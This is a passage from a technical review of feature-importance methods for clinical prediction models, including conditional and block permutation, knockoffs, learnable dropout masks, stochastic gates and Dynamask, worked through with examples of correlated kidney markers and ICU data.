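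Shuffling residuals is only safe if their size and shape don't depend on the other variables. *Disentangled Feature Importance* notes that this holds when the variables are independent or jointly normal, but is a restrictive assumption otherwise. Creatinine, for example, is much harder to predict in patients with kidney disease than in healthy people. Adding a residual of −2 mg/dL from a patient on dialysis to a healthy patient's predicted 0.9 gives a negative concentration. Shuffling residuals also works poorly for missingness indicators, because a predicted probability plus a shuffled residual is rarely 0 or 1. For these indicators, it is better to fit a random forest to the variable and draw replacement values from patients whom the forest groups together.

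### The evidence from deep networks

Chamma and colleagues explain why ordinary permutation flags useless variables. They study a linear model that has given some weight ŵⱼ to a variable with no effect on the outcome. As the number of test patients grows, the variable's score approaches

2 ŵⱼ uᵀC(w − ŵ).

Here u contains the coefficients for predicting xⱼ from the other variables, C is the covariance matrix of those variables, and w and ŵ are their true and fitted weights. If xⱼ is unrelated to the other variables, u is zero and so is the score. Otherwise the score generally doesn't approach zero as more test patients are added, because the errors in the weights come from the training data.

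For example, suppose the outcome is x₂ + ε, the correlation is the usual 0.9, and a model has learned 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Although x₁ adds no information once x₂ is known, it scores 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.018. It would get the same score if the model had learned −0.1x₁ + 1.1x₂. A model that gives one correlated variable too much weight tends to give the other too little, so these errors usually produce positive scores.

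Conditional permutation gives x₁ a score of 0 for both models. The replacement values have the same relationship to x₂ as the originals, and neither set adds information about the outcome beyond what x₂ provides, so the average loss stays the same. Chamma and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of models, the conditional score of a useless variable approaches zero as the training and test data grow, and that dividing the score by its standard error gives a valid test.

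The 0.018 is due partly to the shuffling and partly to the model in the example, which is not an ideal predictor and uses x₁. According to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), an ideal predictor does not use a variable that adds nothing to the others, so ordinary permutation gives that variable a score of zero.

Chamma and colleagues compared conditional permutation, using a deep network, with PermFIT, which had a false alarm rate of nearly one in five in its own developers' simulation. Their first test had 300 patients and 100 variables in ten blocks, with correlations of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 within a block. Five variables from different blocks affected the outcome, partly through curved effects and an interaction. PermFIT flagged too many useless variables as the correlation rose, while conditional permutation kept its false alarm rate to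 the intended 5%. Both methods ranked useful variables above useless ones almost equally well.

The pattern was the same with 50 variables, a correlation of 0.8, five kinds of outcome and samples of 100 to 1,000 patients. Even with 10,000 patients, PermFIT flagged too many useless variables. Conditional permutation improved the significance test far more than the ranking, so a developer who only wants the top ten variables may gain little from it.

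Removing variables and retraining also kept false alarms at the intended rate, but found few of the useful variables in the main comparison. The retrained model there was a random forest, which predicted some outcomes less well than the deep network. When Chamma and colleagues retrained the same deep network instead, the method ranked variables well too, but took far longer than conditional permutation.

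Chamma and colleagues used networks to predict age, cognition, mood and habits such as smoking from brain scans and social variables, using real data from 8,357 UK Biobank volunteers. Conditional permutation and PermFIT mostly agreed. They differed most on age, where conditional permutation rejected 16 of the 66 brain measurements that PermFIT selected. Chamma and colleagues attribute this to false positives from PermFIT, caused by correlations between brain measurements.

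Another of their experiments weakens that explanation. They kept the 671 real UK Biobank variables but generated artificial outcomes from a random selection of them. PermFIT's false alarm rate was on target, because most of the variables were only weakly correlated. The 16 rejected measurements may therefore include some that do help to predict age but add too little information beyond the other scans for the test to detect. This can't be checked, because nobody knows which variables truly predict the real outcomes.

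### Knockoffs and realistic replacement values

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable, made without looking at the outcome. It relates to the other variables as the original does, and swapping it with the original leaves the joint distribution of all the variables and their knockoffs unchanged.

Researchers use knockoffs in two ways. They can train a model on the real variables and the knockoffs together, then subtract each knockoff's importance from that of its original. For a useless variable, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative differences is a rough estimate of how many large positive ones are false, which researchers use to control the false discovery rate. They can also replace a variable with its knockoff in the input to a trained model and record the rise in loss, without retraining. In the two-marker example, this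 rise can again be 0.38, depending on how the knockoff is built.

Chamma and colleagues warn that knockoffs can cause large errors if the process that generates them departs even slightly from the real distribution. In their comparison, replacing variables with knockoffs controlled false alarms but found few of the useful variables, though the model was again a random forest.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) keep replacement values in a realistic range by converting each variable's ranks to the matching values of a standard normal distribution, shuffling the residuals on that scale, and converting the results back. No replacement value can then fall below the lowest value in the dataset, so creatinine cannot be negative. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted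 variables are jointly normal, a condition known as a Gaussian copula. They also generate knockoffs on the converted scale.

This conversion works for skewed laboratory results but not for columns with many identical values, because identical values have tied ranks. In the pneumonia table, heart rate is 0 for 91% of patients, so no conversion of its ranks can produce a normal distribution.

Borgonovo and colleagues reran the ten-variable simulation and calculated the correct conditional scores. For both x₁ and x₂, the correct score is 0.1667 at a correlation of 0 and 0.0332 at 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, the new method gave scores close to 0.0332 for the linear regression and the neural network, while the random forest's scores varied more. Ordinary permutation gave scores that stayed near 0.1667 for the linear regression and the network, and well above it only for the forest.

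The network result differs from Hooker and Mentch's, whose networks inflated the importance of both variables. The new network explained about 99% of the variance in fresh data, so it had probably learned the straight-line relationship well enough to extrapolate correctly. How much impossible patients distort importance scores therefore depends on the network.

A dataset of Boston house prices produced a much more extreme case. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with a term for every pair of variables, and it predicted test prices better than a network or a forest. Ordinary permutation gave a score of about 220 to the share of land zoned for large plots. The variance of the prices is only 84, so shuffling this one variable made the model far worse than guessing the average price for every house. The Gaussian method lowered the score to 0.72, while knockoffs lowered it only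 to 54.

Borgonovo and colleagues judged that extrapolation had little impact overall for the network and the forest. Yet the network's ordinary score for access to highways was about 300% higher than its conditional score. They describe this as inflation, but a gap that large can occur without inflation. In the two-marker example, the ordinary score is 426% higher than the conditional one, although the model is exactly right for every combination of values. The gap for highway access may only mean that other variables carry the same information.

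Plotting the model's predictions before and after shuffling is a better check for extrapolation. In the Boston regression, ordinary shuffling produced a long tail of extreme predictions, which the Gaussian method removed. A developer of a clinical model could look for predicted risks that jump to nearly 0 or nearly 1 when a variable is shuffled.

Interventional SHAP can have the same problem. For one house with a price of 8.8, the regression predicted 6.0, but SHAP attributed 448 to the tax rate alone. Some of the predictions used to calculate that figure were around −1,000.

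### Shuffling related variables together

Block permutation shuffles a predefined group of variables together, such as all 48 hourly heart rates or all the kidney tests, so the model cannot use one member of the group in place of another. The score of 7.6 for the two markers together comes from block permutation.

Hüppi and colleagues checked their dementia ranking with block permutation, grouping variables by brain region or type of assessment. Neuropsychological tests contributed most in both cohorts. The volumes of the hippocampus and amygdala, two regions involved in memory, mattered more than other brain measurements in one cohort but not in the other.

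Shuffling a block still creates impossible patients if the block is correlated with variables outside it. Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023), in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, therefore predict every variable in a group from the other groups and shuffle the residuals of the whole group together. In their simulation, 1,000 patients had 50 variables in ten groups, with a correlation of 0.8 within groups and between 0 and 0.8 across them. This conditional shuffling, used with a deep network, kept the false-positive rate at 5% throughout. Ordinary block shuffling exceeded that rate when the groups were strongly correlated with each other.

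Large groups are slow to process. Chamma and colleagues added a network layer that compresses each group into a short linear summary, and then shuffled the summaries. With 1,000 variables in ten groups, this roughly halved the computing time without noticeably worsening the selection.

They also predicted age for the same 8,357 UK Biobank volunteers. Nearly all the groups of brain measurements were significant at the 0.001 level, and lifestyle and education were among the strongest predictors even after accounting for the brain groups. Retraining without the non-significant groups barely changed performance, with an average error of 2.9 years. So the significant groups held nearly all the predictive information, though some may not have been necessary.

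Choosing the groups takes judgement. Doctors can interpret groups based on clinical knowledge, but these groups may separate correlated variables. Clustering by correlation keeps those variables together, but can produce groups with no clear meaning. A high score for a group such as "kidney tests" also doesn't show which tests the network uses.

### What a low conditional score means

Critics object that conditional scores address a different question, as they do in the dispute over SHAP. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) prefers conditional scores for learning about the data, but not for debugging a model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) adds that conditional methods may show an effect for a variable that the model does not use. This can happen with conditional SHAP, but not with conditional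 permutation, because replacing an unused input leaves every prediction unchanged.

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines three measures of the information in a variable: how much it improves predictions on its own, how much it adds to all the others, and its average contribution over every order in which the variables could be added (the Shapley version). In the two-marker example, the same marker scores from 0.19 to 3.61 depending on the measure.

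| Question about one marker | Score |
|---|---|
| How much does the model's error rise if the marker is shuffled? | 2 |
| How much does it rise if only the unpredictable part is shuffled? | 0.38 |
| How much does the best model lose without the marker? | 0.19 |
| How much does the marker improve predictions on its own? | 3.61 |
| How much does it improve them on average over both orders? | 1.9 |

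Only the Shapley scores of the two markers add up to 3.8, the total improvement from having both.

More seriously, a conditional score can make a real cause look irrelevant. If the correlation between urea nitrogen and creatinine were 0.99 instead of 0.9, each would score about 0.04, and if they were identical, both would score 0. This would happen even if urea nitrogen harmed patients directly and creatinine only tracked it. Chamma and colleagues accept this and say it follows from the definition of conditional importance. They advise removing near-duplicates before the analysis or testing variables in groups.

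For linear and additive models, *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (2025) undoes the shrinkage by deriving the ordinary score from the conditional one. In the two-marker example, dividing the conditional score of 0.38 by the unpredictable share of the variance, 0.19, gives the ordinary score of 2. With near-duplicates, the divisor is close to zero, so a small error in estimating it changes the result greatly.

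Switching back to ordinary permutation would not reliably give causal variables high scores either. When two variables are near-duplicates and only one causes the outcome, the network may put most of its weight on the other. Shuffling the causal variable would then change the predictions little, so it would get a low score.

So a low conditional score is a good reason to skip a test when the others are already available, but it is a poor reason to drop a variable from a list of possible causes. Reporting the block score beside it prevents the most damaging misreading, that the model makes little use of the variable's information. The two kidney markers have a block score of 7.6 and a conditional score of 0.38 each, so the model relies heavily on kidney function, and either test can largely replace the other.

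## Learnable dropout on the inputs

A learnable dropout mask switches inputs on and off at random with trained probabilities, so it disturbs many variables at once, whereas permutation importance disturbs one variable or one chosen group at a time. Chang, Rampasek and Goldenberg (2017) introduced this way of ranking variables in biology and medicine in *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models*. They argued that it ranks correlated variables better than LASSO, a linear regression that penalises the absolute size of its weights and tends to keep only one of several correlated variables. But a dropout mask can also keep one of two equally useful markers and drop the other.

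### How Dropout Feature Ranking works

Ordinary dropout switches off random units inside a network during training, at a rate the developer chooses, to reduce overfitting. Chang and colleagues applied dropout to the inputs instead and made the dropout probabilities trainable.

1. Train a network on the prediction task in the usual way.
2. Give each input j a switch zⱼ, which is 1 (on) with keep probability θⱼ and 0 (off) otherwise. Start every θⱼ at 0.5.
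3. For each patient in a batch, draw a fresh set of switches, multiply every input by its switch, and run the network on the result.
4. Adjust the keep probabilities to lower the loss below.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a few hundred passes through the data, then rank the inputs by keep probability, highest first.

The loss has two parts:

loss = average log loss of the masked predictions + λ × average number of inputs left on.

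The penalty λ pushes the switches towards off. If it is too weak, nearly every input stays on. The paper calls θⱼ a dropout rate, but in its formulas a higher θⱼ keeps the input on more often, so θⱼ is a keep probability.

Chang and colleagues don't explicitly say that the network's weights stay fixed in step 4, but their description implies it. They present the method as an analysis of a pre-trained model, and their loss depends only on θ. On hospital data, they train the network on one set of patients, then fit the switches to separate validation patients. The keep probabilities therefore describe one trained network, as permutation scores do.

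Step 4 needs the derivative of the loss with respect to θⱼ, and a switch that jumps between 0 and 1 doesn't provide one. The Concrete relaxation replaces it with a smooth switch. It draws a random number u evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

zⱼ = sigmoid( [ log(θⱼ / (1 − θⱼ)) + log(u / (1 − u)) ] / t ),

where sigmoid(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ) and t is a setting called the temperature. All the randomness is now in u, so zⱼ changes smoothly with θⱼ. At any temperature, zⱼ exceeds ½ with probability exactly θⱼ. A low temperature pushes the values towards 0 and 1. Chang and colleagues use t = 0.1. With a keep probability of 0.5, about 89% of the draws then fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% at t = 1.

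They also raise λ gradually over the first 30 passes through the data. *Feature Ranking by Variational Dropout for Classification Using Thermograms*, which applied the same kind of ranking to heat images of diabetic patients' feet, explains that a full penalty from the start could remove many inputs before the model has learned anything useful from them. In that study, the penalty rises during 400 of the 500 training passes.

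### What an input of zero means

Turning a switch off sets its input to 0. Developers usually standardise numeric variables to mean 0 and variance 1, so 0 stands for the population average. In the two-marker example, replacing urea nitrogen with its average raises the squared error by 1, half as much as shuffling does.

Replacing a marker with its average can still produce unusual patients. With one marker switched off, the two markers differ by more than 1.34 in about 18% of patients, compared with one in 370 real patients and a third of patients after shuffling. In this example, dropout therefore makes the network extrapolate less than shuffling does, but much more than real data do. The average itself may also be an unusual value. For example, a few patients with kidney failure raise the average creatinine above what most patients have.

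Missingness indicators are harder to interpret. For the PhysioNet 2012 data, Chang and colleagues reversed the usual coding, so that an indicator is 1 if nobody took the measurement and 0 if someone did, and they filled missing values with 0. If nobody measured a patient's lactate, switching off the indicator gives the network the same input as for a patient whose lactate was measured every hour and was exactly average every time. Under the usual coding, switching off both the value and the indicator would represent a patient whose lactate nobody measured.

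When an input records whether a test was done, neither of its values means "no information". Hourly lactate tests suggest that the doctors were worried, and an absence of tests suggests that they weren't. Dropout replaces the input with zero, which means "not tested" under one coding and "tested" under the other, so the same variable could get a different keep probability just because the developer reversed the coding.

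### The penalty as a price

λ is the price of keeping an input. If the inputs are independent and the model is linear, an input is worth keeping when switching it off would raise the loss by more than λ.

The ranking from learnable dropout is more fragile than it looks because it depends on how the switches are trained. With true on-off switches, the average loss changes linearly as one keep probability moves from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed, so it is lowest at 0 or 1. Fully trained switches would therefore only sort the inputs into kept and dropped. The intermediate probabilities that produce a finer ranking come from using smooth switches and from stopping training before the probabilities reach 0 or 1. More useful inputs tend to rank higher because their probabilities rise faster, but the order can also depend on λ, the learning rate and the length of training.

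Chang and colleagues found that a strong penalty on the SUPPORT2 data pushed most keep probabilities towards 0, while a weak one left them all close to 1. A ranking is most informative when the penalty is between these extremes. They chose the penalty weight λ by cross-validation, with values from 0.001 to 1 across seven experiments. In an earlier version of their paper, they noted that the best λ for selecting variables is usually larger than the best λ for prediction. With real records, a developer can tune λ only for prediction, and so may well set it too low for selecting variables. Huang (2025), in *ShuffleGate*, names complicated tuning as one of two main obstacles to using such methods in large industrial models.

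### Tests on artificial data

The final version of the paper has two simulations, each with 10,000 samples and 40 independent variables, 20 of them useless. In the additive simulation, the outcome is a sum of the useful variables. The first variable always contributes, the second 95% of the time, and so on down to 5% for the twentieth. In the other simulation, the useful variables are multiplied in ten pairs and the products are summed, with each successive pair contributing less often.

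Chang and colleagues measured how well each ranking matched the true order, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match. They tested two simple methods that use the same kind of network. "Mean" replaces one variable at a time with its average, and "Shuffle" is ordinary permutation importance. Both measure the rise in loss on the training data. They also tested Deep Feature Selection, which Li, Chen and Wasserman introduced in 2016. It multiplies each input by a trainable weight, penalises the absolute size of these weights, and ranks the inputs by them.

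| Method | Additive, all 40 | Additive, top 5 | Pairs, all 40 | Pairs, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout Feature Ranking | 0.933 | 0.920 | 0.909 | 0.949 |
| Mean | 0.928 | 0.860 | 0.910 | 0.949 |
| Shuffle | 0.931 | 0.820 | 0.900 | 0.949 |
| Random forest | 0.921 | 0.860 | 0.904 | 0.885 |
| Deep Feature Selection | 0.902 | 0.780 | 0.892 | 0.453 |

Dropout Feature Ranking hardly improves on the two simple methods. The useless variables are tied in the true ranking, so no ranking of all 40 variables can score above about 0.935. For the top five with pairs, the highest possible score is 0.949, which all three methods reached. The only sizeable difference between them is in the additive top five, where swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect list lowers the score to 0.9. Dropout Feature Ranking therefore leads "Shuffle" by about one swap per run, and its lead over "Mean" is smaller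 than the standard deviation between runs.

One would expect this result if the variables were independent. Removing several at once can show that they substitute for one another, but here none do.

Deep Feature Selection did much worse on the top pairs. Its weights aren't limited to between 0 and 1, so a later layer can compensate for a small weight with a large one, which makes the size of a weight a poor guide to importance. Chang and colleagues point out that it would be fairer to rank features by the order in which their weights reach zero as the penalty grows, but this would take hundreds of training runs.

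### Tests on hospital data

In the SUPPORT2 experiment, the models predicted death in hospital from 47 inputs. The network was right 78.6% of the time and a random forest 83.0%. Since 74% of the patients survived, the network did little better than it would have by predicting survival for everyone. This limits how much a ranking of its inputs can reveal about the disease.

Chang and colleagues compared rankings by keeping only the top variables and either setting the rest to zero in the trained network or retraining it without them. Dropout Feature Ranking compared favourably with the other methods, but so did a ranking based on a separate statistical test of each variable. Chang and colleagues infer that individually predictive variables are enough to explain the outcome in SUPPORT2. Their method showed the clearest advantages on two larger, non-medical datasets, one from particle physics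 and one of songs and their release years.

Their main clinical test used 4,000 intensive care patients from PhysioNet 2012, of whom 554 died in hospital. The inputs were 37 variables and their indicators over 48 hours, and the model was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. Averaged over 40 random splits of the patients, its AUC was 0.808, compared with 0.796 for a random forest. The two models' top ten variables were:

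| Rank | Random forest | Dropout Feature Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Urine output | Glasgow Coma Scale |
| 2 | Glasgow Coma Scale | Urine output |
| 3 | Heart rate | Urea nitrogen |
| 4 | Systolic pressure (arterial line) | Mechanical ventilation |
| 5 | Temperature | Temperature |
| 6 | Systolic pressure (cuff) | Heart rate |
| 7 | Mean pressure (cuff) | Lactate |
| 8 | Weight | Weight |
| 9 | Diastolic pressure (cuff) | Diastolic pressure (cuff) |
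| 10 | Mean pressure (arterial line) | Systolic pressure (arterial line) |

The Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside score of consciousness, predicted death significantly better on its own than urine output, which the forest ranked first. With more variables, the two rankings performed more similarly. In the earlier version of the paper, the forest's ranking did slightly better when the researchers retrained a forest with the chosen variables, and the dropout ranking did slightly better when they retrained the recurrent network.

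Five of the forest's ten variables are blood pressures, but only two of the dropout list's five are, and they rank last. The top three are urea nitrogen, mechanical ventilation and lactate, even though lactate is measured about 20 times less often than heart rate in the data. The two rankings describe different models, which could explain the difference. A penalty on the number of inputs should also have this effect, because a fifth blood pressure incurs the same penalty as a lactate test but adds less information. This is useful for choosing a short list of tests, but the ranking may understate how much the network uses blood pressure, because several low-ranked readings can matter a lot together.

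Dropout Feature Ranking beat "Mean" in every PhysioNet comparison, which is better evidence for it than the simulations, where the two were nearly equal. However, Chang and colleagues left permutation importance ("Shuffle") out of the PhysioNet tests, so their results do not show whether Dropout Feature Ranking beats it on time-stamped records. They also applied Dropout Feature Ranking to a model of how cancer cells respond to the drug bortezomib, with 903 genes as inputs.

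### Two equal markers, one switch left on

The two-marker example shows how the penalty affects correlated variables. The table gives the squared error above the noise, plus the penalty, for each choice of markers.

| Markers kept | Weights fixed at (1, 1) | Weights retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2λ | 2λ |
| One | 1 + λ | 0.19 + λ |
| Neither | 3.8 | 3.8 |

With fixed weights, keeping both markers gives the lowest loss if λ is below 1, keeping only one does if λ is between 1 and 2.8, and dropping both does if λ is above 2.8. In the middle range, one marker, effectively picked at random, gets a keep probability near 1 and the other gets one near 0.

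Training breaks a tie between the two keep probabilities. Suppose λ is 1.9 and both probabilities start at 0.5, where they balance exactly. If random draws nudge urea nitrogen's probability down, creatinine becomes more valuable, because dropping both markers raises the loss by 3.8, while dropping one raises it by only 1. Creatinine's probability then rises. Because creatinine is kept more often, urea nitrogen becomes less valuable and its probability falls further.

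If the markers were uncorrelated, dropping one would raise the loss by 1 and dropping both would raise it by 2. Both would be kept for λ below 1 and dropped for λ above 1, and keeping just one would not be strictly best at any λ. The arbitrary choice between the markers therefore comes from their correlation.

If the weights can adapt, as in methods that train the network and the switches together, the problem starts at a much smaller λ. A network retrained with one marker loses only 0.19, so the best choice is to drop the other marker once λ exceeds 0.19 and keep the remaining one until λ reaches 3.61.

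Real markers are rarely exactly equal, but small differences can have the same effect. With fixed weights of 1.05 and 0.95, the permutation scores are about 2.2 and 1.8. For any λ between about 0.9 and 2.9, the best mask keeps only the marker with the larger weight. A small difference in reliance therefore puts one marker at the top of the ranking and the other at the bottom, and if retraining reversed the weights, the two markers would swap places.

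Chang and colleagues tested stability by running their method on SUPPORT2 with five random seeds, and the keep probabilities of all 47 inputs were nearly the same across runs. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one dataset and one value of λ. If that λ was low enough to keep both inputs in every correlated pair, the results would be stable, but they wouldn't show whether this holds at higher values.

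### The case for handling correlation well

Chang and colleagues criticise LASSO and Deep Feature Selection because a penalty on the absolute size of the weights tends to pick one of several correlated variables arbitrarily. In the two-marker example, however, LASSO with unlimited data shrinks both weights to 1 − λ/3.8, so they remain equal until both reach zero. With few patients, noise makes the weights unequal, and LASSO may drop one marker. A penalty on the number of inputs can drop one even without noise.

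The earlier version of the paper did test correlated variables. It used 1,000 samples from two classes and 100 variables, 60 of them useless. For each of the other 40, the average differed between the classes in proportion to the variable's number, so variable 40 should have ranked as the most important and variable 1 as the least. The correlation between these 40 variables ranged from 0 to 0.9. Dropout Feature Ranking and the random forest matched the intended order best at every correlation, well ahead of LASSO and Deep Feature Selection.

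But at a correlation of 0.9, the intended order differs from the order of importance in an ideal model, which weights each variable roughly in proportion to its own shift minus the average shift of all 40. Variable 1 therefore gets almost as large a weight as variable 40, with the opposite sign, because comparing the two cancels the fluctuations they share. Variable 20, whose shift is close to average, gets almost no weight. The test gives the best score to a ranking by how informative each variable is on its own, so a ranking that correctly described an ideal model would score worse. The final version of the paper replaced this simulation with the two that use independent variables, so it has no controlled test of correlation.

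Chang and colleagues also suggest that the method works like a random forest, which trains its trees on different subsets of the variables. A tree trained without creatinine learns to use urea nitrogen instead, so both markers get credit. But the network's weights are fixed, so it uses urea nitrogen the same way whether or not creatinine is masked. The comparison would be more convincing if the network learned new weights under each mask.

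### Training the network and the switches together

Yamada and colleagues (2018), in *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates*, train the weights and the switches at the same time, so a single run produces both a model and a list of variables. They call each switch a stochastic gate and compute it as

zⱼ = max(0, min(1, μⱼ + ε)),

where ε is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and a fixed standard deviation σ, and the trainable centre μⱼ starts at 0.5. The penalty is λ times the expected number of gates above zero. After training, the noise is removed and any gate with μⱼ at or below 0 closes completely. The Concrete relaxation never gives exactly zero, so it ranks the inputs without removing any.

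The noise also occasionally reopens closed gates, which lets their inputs return to the model. Without it, an input whose gate closes early in training gets no further gradient and is permanently excluded. In one example with noise, a useful variable came back after 4,000 passes through the data.

Yamada and colleagues argue that Concrete-type switches select variables inconsistently because their logistic noise produces more extreme values than Gaussian noise. They compared stochastic gates with the Hard-Concrete switch, a variant that can reach exactly 0 and 1, on telling handwritten 3s from 8s. They tuned λ to keep about six pixels and repeated the training from 20 random starts. The stochastic gates chose much the same pixels each time, while the Hard-Concrete switches chose widely different ones. The two methods scored 92.4% and 91.7%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference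 in stability.

Their tests with correlated variables are less demanding than the two-marker example. In a linear regression, neighbouring variables had a correlation of only 0.3. In a harder test, five variables determined the class, 15 more were random mixtures of those five, and 480 were noise. The gates selected exactly five variables over a wide range of λ. But this test has a right answer, because the original five are a better choice than the mixtures. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that if a dataset contains copies of a variable, it isn't clear which one a method should select.

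On METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset with gene activity and clinical variables, the gates kept two of 221 variables. The concordance index, the probability that a model ranks two patients' survival times in the right order, was 0.633, compared with 0.612 for a similar network with all the variables. LASSO kept 44 variables and reached 0.580. The two-variable result is impressive for such a compact model, but it doesn't show that the other 219 variables are irrelevant to survival. As *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) points out, two sets with no variables in common can give very similar predictions.

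### Switching correlated variables together

One precaution is to remove near-duplicate inputs before fitting the switches. *State-of-the-Art Features for Early-Stage Detection of Diabetic Foot Ulcers Based on Thermograms* dropped variables with a correlation above 0.95, which cut the inputs in two of its datasets from 188 to 141, and then ranked the rest with several methods, including Concrete dropout. This prevents the most arbitrary choices during training, but somebody still has to choose which duplicate to remove, and the filter would keep both variables in a pair like urea nitrogen and creatinine, with a correlation of 0.9.

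Lee, Imrie and van der Schaar (2022), in *Self-Supervision Enhanced Feature Selection with Correlated Gates*, present a method for datasets with few labelled patients and strongly correlated variables. It first trains a network on unlabelled patients, using tasks that force it to learn from incomplete sets of variables, and then uses the labelled patients to find the relevant variables. In both phases, the switches that turn variables on and off follow the correlations in the data. *Self-supervised Learning for Tabular Data*, a set of reading notes, explains that highly correlated variables are more likely to be off at the same time, which stops the network from solving the first tasks by copying a missing value from its near-duplicate. On clinical and molecular data, the selected variables gave better predictions than those from competing methods.

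Better prediction doesn't imply a fairer ranking. If each marker in the two-marker example has its own keep probability, correlating the switches does not keep the two markers tied. The loss is still lowest when each probability is 0 or 1, where the correlation has no effect. With fixed weights and λ between 1 and 2.8, one marker is still dropped. *Differentiable Feature Selection, a Reparameterization Approach* (2021) even uses correlated switches for the opposite purpose, to avoid selecting variables that repeat each other.

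A single switch for both markers preserves the tie. The loss is 2λ with the switch on and 3.8 with it off, so both markers are kept until λ reaches 1.9 and then dropped together. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Through Group Discovery* (2025) uses a similar method, learning groups of related variables and gating each group. It selects groups that preserve the structure of the data without using any outcome, so it would need a prediction loss to rank variables for a model of hospital death. For known groups, such as the kidney tests or a laboratory value and its indicator, a developer can assign one switch to each group.

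### Gates in recent clinical models

Stochastic gates are now a standard component of larger models. *GRAFT* (Ashhad, Hoehndorf and Henao, 2026) uses them in a model of survival times that adds a small network to a linear formula. All patients in a batch share the same gates, so the model learns one set of variables for the whole population. Its loss is the negative rank correlation between predicted and actual survival times, with λ = 0.01, so a gate has to improve that correlation by roughly 0.01 to be worth keeping open.

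GRAFT had the highest concordance index on five of six public clinical datasets. On SUPPORT, a dataset of 8,873 seriously ill patients, it reached 0.614, compared with 0.607 for a deep network without gates and 0.569 for Cox regression, the standard linear model of survival. Cox regression did better on a dataset of AIDS patients (0.764 against 0.730). Only about 92 patients in that dataset had the event of interest, too few to train the more complex model well.

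Ashhad and colleagues isolated the effect of the gates by training the model with and without them and adding columns of random noise to the data. On a breast cancer dataset without added noise, the two versions scored about the same, 0.673 with gates and 0.676 without. With ten noise columns for every real variable, the scores fell to 0.669 with gates and 0.618 without.

The gates protect the model from useless inputs. But every noise column was independent of the real variables, so the experiment doesn't show how the gates divide importance between correlated inputs. Ashhad and colleagues criticise LASSO for selecting unstably among correlated predictors, but do not test their own gates for the same problem. Anyone using GRAFT's open gates as a list of risk factors would need to check this first, for example by retraining the model several times.

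A single set of gates can also hide variables that matter only for some patients. *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (Sristi, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2023) uses a second network to set the gates according to context, such as a patient's age or sex. The gate for a test could then be open for an 80-year-old and closed for a 30-year-old. Other methods fit a separate mask to each patient.

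## Learned masks for individual patients and time points

Keep probabilities rank variables such as lactate for a whole population. A doctor looking at one patient's predicted risk of 40% wants to know which of that patient's results, at which hours, led to the prediction. A mask can address this question if it has a separate value for each variable at each hour and the developer fits those values to a single stay. With 31 variables over 48 hours, the mask has 1,488 values instead of 31.

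### How Dynamask fits a mask to one stay

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, introduced Dynamask, which explains the predictions of an already trained network. Its mask is a grid of the same shape as the patient's record. The entry mₜᵢ, for variable i at hour t, lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 marks the measurement as important. The network receives an altered record,

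mₜᵢ xₜᵢ + (1 − mₜᵢ) μₜᵢ,

where μₜᵢ is the average of the same variable over a window of W hours on either side. A mask value of 1 leaves the measurement alone. A value of 0 replaces it with the local average, which hides a sudden jump in heart rate but keeps the general level.

The mask values minimise

loss = prediction error + λₐ × size penalty + λ_c × smoothness penalty.

The prediction error is the cross-entropy between the network's outputs for the original and altered records. The user chooses what share of the cells to highlight, such as 10%. The size penalty is then the squared distance between the sorted mask values and a list that is 90% zeros and 10% ones, so it controls the number of highlighted cells and pushes each value towards 0 or 1. The smoothness penalty adds up the jumps in each variable's mask from one hour to the next.

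1. Set every mask value to 0.5.
2. Alter the record, run the network and compute the loss.
3. Adjust the mask values to lower the loss, keeping them between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times while raising λₐ, typically a thousandfold. The early steps separate useful cells from useless ones, and the late steps make the mask almost binary.

A deletion variant instead looks for the cells whose replacement changes the prediction most. Crabbé and van der Schaar used it on hospital data, where fitting one patient's mask took 3.58 seconds.

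### Steady variables and neighbouring hours

In that experiment, W was 48. A window of 48 hours in each direction covers the whole stay, so the "local" average was the patient's own average. λ_c was 0, so nothing encouraged smoothness.

When Dynamask replaces a variable with its own average, it can detect whether the network relies on changes during a stay, but not whether it relies on a steady level. Age, for example, was an input with the same value in every hour, so replacing it with its average changes nothing and the mask can't show whether the network relies on it. The same is true of a dangerously high creatinine result that the developer has carried forward through the whole stay.

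Correlation between neighbouring hours causes a related problem. Suppose a network adds a patient's last two heart rates, both 2 standard deviations above the population average, and outputs 4. If hidden values are replaced with the local average, hiding either or both leaves the output at 4, so neither hour looks important. If they are replaced with the population average, both hours matter, but when the size penalty allows only one cell, the mask selects one arbitrarily, as a global mask can with the two blood markers.

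The smoothness penalty discourages such splits, but it also spreads importance over both hours when the network uses only the last one, so a smooth mask isn't necessarily faithful. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) recommends Dynamask and its successor ExtremalMask partly because their scores varied little from hour to hour in two example patients, which is evidence only of smoothness. Scoring several hours as a block, as TIME does, avoids arbitrary choices between them. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) uses masks over frequencies as well as times, which can represent a slow trend as a few components instead of dozens of correlated hours.

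### Learning the replacement values

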